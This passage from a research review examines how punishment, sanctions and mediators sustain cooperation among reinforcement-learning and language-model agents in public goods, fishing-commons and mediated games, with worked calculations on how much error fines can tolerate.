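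In one condition, an agent that ate a poisonous berry was marked by a change of colour visible to the others. Any agent could fire a punishing beam, which made it lose 20 points and the target lose 35. If the target was marked, the punisher also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Punishers therefore gained points on average if more than about 57 percent of their targets were marked.

Without the rule, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berries. They could not connect the loss with a berry they had eaten 100 steps earlier, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. With the rule, they first learned not to hit unmarked agents and then became better at hitting marked ones. They then learned to avoid the poisonous berries, because punishment followed eating them much sooner than the poison's effect did.

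This accuracy did not always last. Some populations relapsed into punishing unmarked agents. The group lost 55 points each time this happened, compared with 20 when a marked agent was punished. There were no relapses when Köster and colleagues added a pointless rule that also marked agents for eating one harmless type of berry. Groups with the extra rule ate fewer forbidden berries late in training, although there were twice as many to avoid. They also earned more in the middle of training, but not at the end.

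Köster and colleagues think the pointless rule helps by giving agents more practice at punishing. If so, successful deterrence can undermine itself, because punishers get less practice when few agents break the rules. They did not establish whether this lack of practice caused the relapses.

The experiment shows that learners can enforce a rule, but not that enforcement makes them contribute to a shared good, because eating poison harmed only the eater and berries were plentiful. The environment also marked every offender correctly, so misdirected punishment came from the agents' own poor aim or judgement.

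### A classifier trained on other agents' punishments

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) had agents learn for themselves what counted as wrongdoing. In one of two games, 16 agents planted and ate berries of three colours. Berries grew faster the more common their colour was, so the group did best by planting only one colour. But planting took time away from eating, and half of the agents preferred red berries and the other half green.

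Agents took on the colour they had last planted and could turn grey when they ate, so a grey agent was usually a free-rider. Any agent could zap another, freezing the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards removed the target for another 25 steps and deducted 10 points from its score.

Each agent used a shared record of every zap to train a classifier, a network that predicted whether others would punish the agent in view. An agent received a small bonus for zapping when its classifier predicted punishment and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it did not.

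Groups with classifiers earned more reward than groups of ordinary learners, even after subtracting what they lost by being punished, and on average more than half of their berry sites had the same colour. They zapped at least as often as the ordinary learners, so the gain must have come from using punishment differently. They also did better in the other game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

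The classifier learns what agents punish, which may not be what harms the group. Agents sometimes zap a rival to get a berry for themselves, and the classifier treats this as disapproval too. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If many agents punish contributors by mistake, an accurate classifier will predict those mistakes, and the bonus will encourage agents to repeat them.

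The designers had to stop the classifier from learning partway through training. When they let it continue in the pollution game, the group's rewards rose sharply and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that agents may have gone on zapping contributors at random after free-riding had become rare, which trained the classifier to recommend punishing contributors. The classifier may instead have forgotten how to recognize free-riding because it received so few examples, which would cause missed punishment rather than false punishment. The experiment does not show which occurred.

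The agents' colours could also be misleading. Once nearly all the berries were the same colour, contributors had little left to plant, so they turned grey and looked like free-riders. To avoid this, agents learned to recolour berries needlessly. The designers solved the problem by making agents less likely to turn grey as one colour took over. They did not measure how many such errors a group could tolerate.

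### A learned detector with a fixed punishment rule

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that combines built-in punishment with a learned judgement of which actions to punish. Each agent trains a network to find which of another agent's actions would most reduce its own reward. The program fines these actions automatically, with larger fines for more harmful ones. It punishes less often if earlier fines have not reduced the other agent's defections.

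In the public goods game, five agents each have one unit to keep or contribute, and the pool is tripled and shared equally. An agent that contributes gets back 0.6 of its own unit, so it loses 0.4. If the four others each fine a free-rider, any fine above 0.1 should deter free-riding. In simulations, the agents cooperated fully when each fine was at least 0.3, even if it cost the punisher as much as 1.4. Fines of 0.2 also worked if they cost the punisher no more than 0.4.

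Tang and colleagues' proof assumes that agents fine every free-rider and no contributor. With the fine of 0.7 that they used in their main test, the deterrence condition for noisy punishers suggests that four punishers with independent errors would still deter free-riding if each misread up to 43 percent of actions. But each fine also costs the punisher 0.7, so at error rates above 36 percent, false punishment would cost a fully contributing group more than the 2 units per agent that it gains from cooperating.

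The study did not test error rates like these, but it compared the trained detector with an untrained one in four other games. The table shows the agents' total reward.

| Game | Trained detector | Untrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.01 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 |
| Stag hunt | 19.0 | 0.01 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 |

In the Coin Game, an agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If both take every coin they can, the gains and losses cancel out on average. A reward of 0.01 therefore suggests that punishment with the untrained detector did nothing to stop agents from taking each other's coins. These figures leave out the fines and the points agents gave up to impose them, so they do not show how much the agents lost through false punishment.

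An untrained detector is also quite different from one that is wrong 10 or 20 percent of the time. Its judgements are arbitrary but consistent, so agents might be fined repeatedly for the same harmless action. The comparison shows that the detector matters, but not how accurate it has to be.

Even a trained detector could wrongly attribute a loss to a nearby agent when a distant one caused it. The detector estimates how one agent's action affects the punisher's reward, given what the others do, but it cannot observe distant agents.

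The rule that reduces ineffective punishment could have mixed effects if the detector made errors. If the detector regularly mistook a contributor for a defector, fines would not reduce that agent's apparent defections, so the program would gradually stop fining it. But the program would also stop fining a free-rider who kept defecting despite the fines.

Tang and colleagues also tested agents that receive a bonus for punishing in line with a learned norm, as in Vinitsky and colleagues' design. In the Coin Game, both agents ended up punishing every action and collected no coins. This was a harsh test, because the method learns from a group and each agent had only one other to learn from. Still, it shows that agents can come to pursue the bonus for punishing instead of the game's own rewards.

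### Accidental free-riding and group fines

Exploration also makes agents free-ride by accident, which is a particular problem for group fines. The following calculation is not from any of these studies. Suppose agents face a committed group fine of 20 tokens, as in Duell and colleagues' experiment, and a free-rider saves 10. Each agent that means to contribute fails with probability ε.

As in that experiment, the fine deters only if the chance that all n − 1 others contribute is at least one half, so

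(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ 0.5.

| Agents in the group | Highest accident rate at which the fine deters | Rounds with a fine if ε is 5% | Average fine per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21% | 19% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7% | 40% | 8.0 |

The last two columns apply when every agent intends to contribute. At an accident rate of 5 percent, a group of ten would still be deterred from free-riding, but it would be fined in two rounds out of five because of accidents alone.

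Cooperation is most at risk early in training. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents started by choosing at random 89 percent of the time, which with two options gives an accident rate of about 44 percent. At that rate, free-riding in a group of four would add only 3.4 tokens to an agent's expected fine while saving it 10, so the agents would learn to free-ride. Once they chose at random less often, the fine would be large enough to sustain cooperation, but by then no agent would gain by being the first to contribute.

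Under peer fines, one agent's accident does not change what another gains by contributing, but the fines are vulnerable to random punishment.

### Punishing one defector at a time

Even accurate punishers may be too few to deter many defectors. Johnson (2015), in *Escaping the Tragedy of the Commons through Targeted Punishment*, simulated 200 players who do not learn but become more likely to cooperate as the threat of punishment grows. Johnson ranked them from most to least willing to cooperate. Under the "single file" strategy, cooperators punish a defector only if the player ranked just ahead of that defector cooperates.

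Suppose the first ten players cooperate and each can inflict 0.4 units of punishment. If they spread it evenly over the 190 defectors, each defector faces about 0.02 units, less than the 0.045 needed to overcome the eleventh player's reluctance to cooperate. Under the single file strategy, the eleventh player faces all 4 units. Once that player cooperates, the threat moves to the twelfth, and so on.

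This strategy could start cooperation among players who all began by defecting, often with much weaker punishment than if cooperators had punished every defector equally. Targeting groups of ten players in turn worked in even more cases. Both strategies still worked well when Johnson made players' willingness to cooperate less predictable and misplaced a quarter of them in the ranking.

But punishers in this model always know who defected, and punishing doesn't lower their own payoffs. If they could misread actions, the strategy might become dangerous after it had succeeded, because the other 199 players would all punish a single cooperator who looked like a defector. In this example the punishment would total almost 80 units, when 1 unit is enough to deter even the most reluctant player.

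### Retaliation that does not deter

Learners can also appear to punish without having learned a rule that deters anyone. The best-known evidence comes from simulated markets where two sellers use Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation. The sellers often settle on high prices, which counts as cooperation between them. If one is forced to cut its price, the other usually cuts too, and both prices then recover. Many economists have interpreted this pattern as punishment.

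Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated this test with 1,024 pairs. The other seller cut its price in 1,013 of them, and both prices recovered in 1,006. However, in 960 pairs the other seller also cut its price after a forced price increase, even though a price increase does not undercut a cartel. A one-period price cut was usually unprofitable, but the best possible deviation raised a seller's profit by 17.5 percent on average. The agents never discovered it because they had stopped exploring. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers that had trained separately, the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level fell by 80 percent.

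*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) takes the opposing view that such retaliation works as an implicit system of penalties, but treats this as an assumption supported by earlier experiments. The audit gives good reason to test that assumption directly, because stable cooperation among learners may only mean that none of them has found a profitable way to defect.

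Noise may change how learners sustain cooperation as well as how much they cooperate. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites work by Dou and colleagues in which Q-learning traders colluded by threatening retaliation when noise was low, and otherwise through a bias in their learning. These agents traded in a market rather than contributing to a public good.

The experiments with people in Bonn and Utrecht deliberately varied how often punishers misread a contribution, but none of the studies of punishing learners described here did so. Tang and colleagues came closest by replacing a trained detector with an untrained one. Johnson varied errors in how players were ranked, but those players did not learn. In the related field of evolutionary games, *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors* (2026) describes the effect of misreading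 others' payoffs on cooperation as still unclear.

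## Language-model agents with sanctions and mediators

Language-model agents can read in the rules that free-riding leads to a fine, which reinforcement learners have to discover by trial and error. In experiments, a program describes the game in words to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and carries out the decision the model writes back. So far there is no good evidence that fines make these agents contribute more, but mediators have clearly helped them cooperate.

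### Choosing a group with sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a version of the 2006 experiment that Lo Iacono and colleagues later repeated with people. Seven agents, all running on the same model, played 15 rounds. In each round, they first chose between a group with sanctions and one without. They then received 20 tokens each and decided how many to contribute to their group's pool, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among its members. Each agent also had another 20 tokens, which members of the group with sanctions could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the target one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away.

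If all seven join the same group and contribute everything, each earns 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributes. A member who keeps all 20 tokens gains 20 − (1.6 × 20)/7 = 15.4, so the other six must together spend just over 5 tokens on punishment to make free-riding unprofitable.

Agents saw every contribution correctly, but the program renumbered the agents each round so that none could track another from round to round. The prompts contained the rules and the results of up to five earlier rounds, but no instruction about what to aim for.

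The simulations ran from January to March 2025. Four of the models were conventional: DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B, and the summer 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The others were OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview from September 2024 and o3-mini from January 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. The simulations used o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort.

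| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round | Lost to punishment per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
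| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 10.6 |

The 93 percent for people comes from the final periods. The results for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, and the others come from five runs each. The last column is a calculation that does not appear in the paper. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total earnings, and a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, so any remaining shortfall should come from punishment.

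The paper defines free-riding as contributing five tokens or fewer. The conventional models never did this. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini free-rode in 69 percent of cases, and its contributions eventually fell to zero. Contributions by o1-preview and by o3-mini at high effort fluctuated, while o3-mini at the two lower effort settings contributed about the same moderate amount whatever happened.

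Every model used more rewards than punishments, while people did the opposite. The few punishments still reduced earnings substantially. Llama's agents contributed 5 tokens more than GPT-4o's but earned less, because they lost about 4 tokens a round to punishment. GPT-4o-mini's agents lost even more. Neither Llama nor GPT-4o-mini produced any free-riders, and more than 80 percent of each model's contributions were 15 tokens or higher, so many of the punishments probably fell on generous contributors. Agents using o3-mini at high effort earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished.

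The threat of punishment probably does not explain the high contributions. Every run offered both kinds of group, so the experiment cannot show what these models would have done if sanctions had been impossible. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did test a weaker punishment, which took one token instead of three. Llama then contributed 18.8 tokens on average, practically the same as before, and o1-mini contributed 6.1. When they raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, which increases the return on contributing, o1-mini contributed only 1.4. Each variation had one run, but the results suggest that the models' habits mattered more than the incentives.

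The agents also had to explain their choices, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories. The cooperative models cited cooperation in 92 percent of their explanations for how much they contributed, compared with 28 percent for o1-mini. They mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment in 31 percent of their explanations for sanctioning decisions, although the renumbering made it impossible to single out a past punisher. These explanations may not reveal what produced the decisions.

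### Adding a punishment stage

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) provides a more direct test by comparing the same game with and without punishment. The game comes from Herrmann and colleagues' study of 16 cities. Each member receives 20 tokens a round, and each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every member. A punishment point again costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the member punished. The players were six Qwen 2.5 models, released in 2024, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Models with more parameters are usually more capable.

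| Parameters (billions) | Final-round contribution, no punishment | Final-round contribution, punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

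Teo compares these changes with an increase of about 12 tokens among people, from 3.0 to 15.2. That benchmark is high, since punishment did not raise contributions in some of the cities Herrmann and colleagues studied. Much of the human gain also comes from preventing a decline. Without punishment, people's contributions in Teo's comparison data fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' rose slightly at every model size. Most of the models were contributing 10 tokens or more by the end even when nobody could punish, so punishment had less room to raise their contributions.

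At three of the six model sizes, agents who contributed more also received more punishment. The 32-billion-parameter model instead punished low contributors more. If the last column counts punishment points, each token an agent contributed in those groups cost it 0.6 tokens and saved it 0.75 in fines. On that reading, fines were just large enough to make contributing worthwhile, yet contributions did not rise. Punishing the wrong agents therefore can't be the only reason that punishment failed.

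Another reason may be how little the agents knew about the fines. Teo's appendix reproduces the prompts word for word. The contribution prompts list earlier contributions and earnings but do not mention fines, and the punishment prompts show only the current round's contributions. If the agents received nothing else, they could not have feared a fine when they decided how much to contribute. They also could not have taken revenge, because they would have had no record of any fines, including their own.

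Teo finds that agents hardly retaliated. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Teo concludes that antisocial punishment, which falls on generous contributors, is a reflex in these models, whereas in people it may be revenge. This fits the results at 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, where generous contributors received more punishment from the first round on, before there was anything to avenge. It fits less well at 7 billion, where first-round punishment fell mainly on low contributors and the antisocial pattern appeared only later.

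Teo cautions that the targeting pattern needs replication because it changes with both the model's size and the wording of the prompt. Teo also notes that the program sometimes could not extract a number from an agent's answer and recorded it as zero, so the measured amount of punishment is a lower bound. Teo thinks this had little effect on the measures of targeting and retaliation, but if the failures were random, they would have pulled both towards zero.

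The contribution figures are also uncertain because they depend on how the sanction is worded. Teo labelled the same sanction a "deduction", "fee", "punishment" or simply "points". For the 14-billion-parameter model, final-round contributions ranged from 5.9 to 10.7 tokens depending on the label. That range is wider than any difference in the table between games with and without punishment. With the "fee" label, the 7-billion-parameter model contributed slightly more than it did without sanctions. No label produced an increase close to the one seen in humans, but the small negative effects could easily be noise.

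### Punishment in a fishing village

In the experiments above, the prompt gives the formula for earnings. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out, so agents have to work out the consequences for themselves. The agents play villagers who fish in a shared lake. In each round, they choose how hard to fish, may punish one other villager, and then propose and vote on a community policy. Fish grow back, but the lake collapses if the villagers catch too many, and a villager who catches too few starves. Gupta and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

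The evidence that punishment works in this village comes from a separate simulation with simple programmed villagers. When Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment after round 15 there, the lake collapsed sooner. They never switched it off for the language models, and they do not report how often those models punished or whom they punished. Under the listed parameters, villagers also lose nothing by punishing. If that applied to the language models too, they had no reason to leave punishment to others.

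Gupta and colleagues removed the shared policy and information about how other villagers were doing. With neither, villages survived for 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 across all the conditions. With only the shared policy, villages that started with selfish instructions lasted 38 rounds. Punishment was possible throughout, so these comparisons don't measure how much it contributed. Voting on what everyone should do may have been enough to coordinate the villagers without fines.

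### Mediators that agents design themselves

Mediators had a better test in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate and used newer models than the studies of punishment. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and a small Qwen3 model, all from 2025, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each agent was prompted to maximise its own points. Every combination of models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other.

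In the plain version of each game, agents played once. With repetition, they played the same partner repeatedly and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, they changed partners every round but saw what each new partner had done before. Contracts let agents agree on payments that depended on their actions.

Under mediation, each agent designed a mediator by specifying what it would do for any number of delegates. The agents then voted for every design they approved of, and the one with the most votes became the mediator. Every agent knew the mediator's plan before choosing whether to delegate to it or play for itself.

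The table shows average earnings on a scale where 0 is what agents earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. With contracts, an agent can earn more than 1 because other agents may pay it.

| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
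| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| All models | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected, whether or not it used reasoning. This complicates the earlier conclusion that reasoning makes models free-ride. However, Tewolde and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave no goal. GPT-4o free-rode about 80 percent of the time in the plain public goods game but never in the earlier study. The instruction may explain part of that difference, as may the sanctions, the repeated rounds or the different version of the model.

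Most of the proposed mediators could deter agents from staying out. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 percent of the proposals made full delegation an equilibrium. The rate was about 22 percent lower in the other two games. In the public goods game, proposals by GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were the most likely to fail. One good proposal is enough if the other agents vote for it, and at least one usually won everyone's approval in most games, though not in the public goods game with a mediator.

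A simple, workable plan for the mediator in that game is to contribute the tokens if all three players delegate and otherwise keep them. Each player has one token, and the pool is multiplied by 1.5. If all three delegate, each earns 1.5. If one stays out and the mediator still contributes for the other two, the outsider earns 2, so a mediator that always contributes encourages free-riding. If the mediator keeps the tokens instead, everyone earns 1.

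The two delegates lose nothing by keeping the tokens, because they also earn 1 if the mediator contributes for them. In Ivanov and colleagues' three-player game, by contrast, the threat lowers the delegates' earnings, which is why it needs commitment. Tewolde and colleagues' public goods game therefore does not test whether language models would design, or believe, a threat that hurts the agents making it. The program also carried out the winning plan automatically, so the agents had no reason to doubt it.

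The main weakness was that GPT-4o and Qwen3 often did not delegate, even after a good plan had won the vote. Tewolde and colleagues describe cases in which GPT-4o recognised that delegating was the best choice but still picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable". Under the one-sentence plan above, the mediator contributes for the agents only if all of them delegate. If each of three agents independently delegates 90 percent of the time, all three do so in only 73 percent of games.

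Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. With a mediator, the resulting population cooperated fully. Against that population, GPT-4o earned 0.25 and Gemini without reasoning earned 1.00, so failing to cooperate with the mediator greatly reduced a model's earnings. Without any mechanism, the same process reduced average earnings from 0.07 to 0.02.

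Reputation worked much less well, perhaps because agents had to judge each other's behaviour themselves. An agent may defect because its partner deserves it, but to the next partner this can look like ordinary free-riding. In one version of the reputation test, agents could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved, which should help them recognise a justified defection. Agents earned 0.23 on average with this information and 0.32 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Agents also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history.

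### Adapting without training

None of these four studies trained its language models on the games. Training changes a model's parameters, so a reinforcement learner that has paid many fines will still act differently in its next game. The language models could only respond to the text in their prompts, which researchers call in-context adaptation. An agent lost whatever it had learned from a game's history once the program stopped including that history in the prompt.

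Some agents do adapt in this way. In the fishing village, DeepSeek-R1's agents first adopted a policy of full-effort fishing but had cut effort to 60 percent by round 10. GPT-4o's agents took until round 30 to reach the same level. In Teo's games without punishment, contributions hardly responded to what happened from round to round. Yet when Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model what the others would contribute, it gave about half a token more for each extra token from them, much as many people do. This responsiveness did not produce the gradual decline in contributions seen in human groups.

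A fine can deter such an agent only if the agent foresees it from the rules or changes its behaviour after paying it. Teo's prompts seem to have made both almost impossible. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' agents could do either, because their prompts explained the sanctions and listed the punishments they had received. A natural test would compare agents' contributions after a fine with those of similar agents that had not been fined, as Grechenig and colleagues did with people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report only how contributions changed over time, which does not separate the effect of fines from that of everything else in the history.

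A mediator depends less on agents adapting. Ivanov and colleagues' reinforcement learners had to experience the mediator's threat over thousands of training rounds, whereas Tewolde and colleagues' agents could read the plan and delegate the first time they played. But in a game played only once, an agent that misunderstands the plan can't correct its mistake. The agents also don't learn in the calculation where users switch to better models, since each model stays the same and only its share of the population changes. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning in games between language models, but to train the mediator.

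A model may also cooperate because it has read about similar games. Gupta and colleagues raise this concern about experiments that state the payoffs openly, which is one reason they left out the formula. Tewolde and colleagues avoided the names of well-known games and gave the actions neutral labels, which makes recognition harder but does not rule it out. An agent that repeats a familiar answer may cooperate in a textbook game but not respond when the size or accuracy of the fines changes.

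### Mistakes that the experiments left out

None of the four experiments included false accusations or errors in what agents saw of one another's actions. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a language model would punish less when told that the record may be wrong, or stop contributing after an undeserved fine.

Some mistakes occurred anyway. When Teo's program failed to read an agent's answer, it entered zero, so a free-rider could escape a fine that the agent had tried to impose. The rate of these missed punishments is unknown. In the fishing village, a policy such as reducing effort "to 0.9 or lower" leaves unclear how low is low enough. Two villagers who see the same effort may judge it differently, and one may punish someone who was trying to comply.

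A calculation suggests how much error the first experiment's groups could tolerate. Suppose that all seven agents are in the group with sanctions, that each contributes everything or nothing, and that each observer misreads a contribution 10 percent of the time. To deter a free-rider, the other six must be ready to spend 15.4 / (3 × 0.8) = 6.4 tokens on punishment when all of them see no contribution. If everyone contributes, each member then loses

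4 × 0.1 × 6.4 = 2.6 tokens

a round to false punishment, including what it spends on punishing others. That leaves more than 9 of the 12 tokens gained from cooperation. GPT-4o-mini's agents lost almost three times as much to punishment when the record was perfect, so for some models the way they use fines may be a bigger problem than moderate noise.

The one-sentence mediator in Tewolde and colleagues' public goods game could tolerate even more error. Suppose it mistakes an outsider for a delegate at some error rate, and fails to notice that all three agents have delegated at the same rate. An outsider then earns 1 plus the error rate, and a delegate earns 1.5 minus half the error rate, so delegating remains the better choice as long as the error rate is below one third. This holds only if the other two agents delegate reliably, which GPT-4o and Qwen3 did not do even when the mediator made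 no mistakes.
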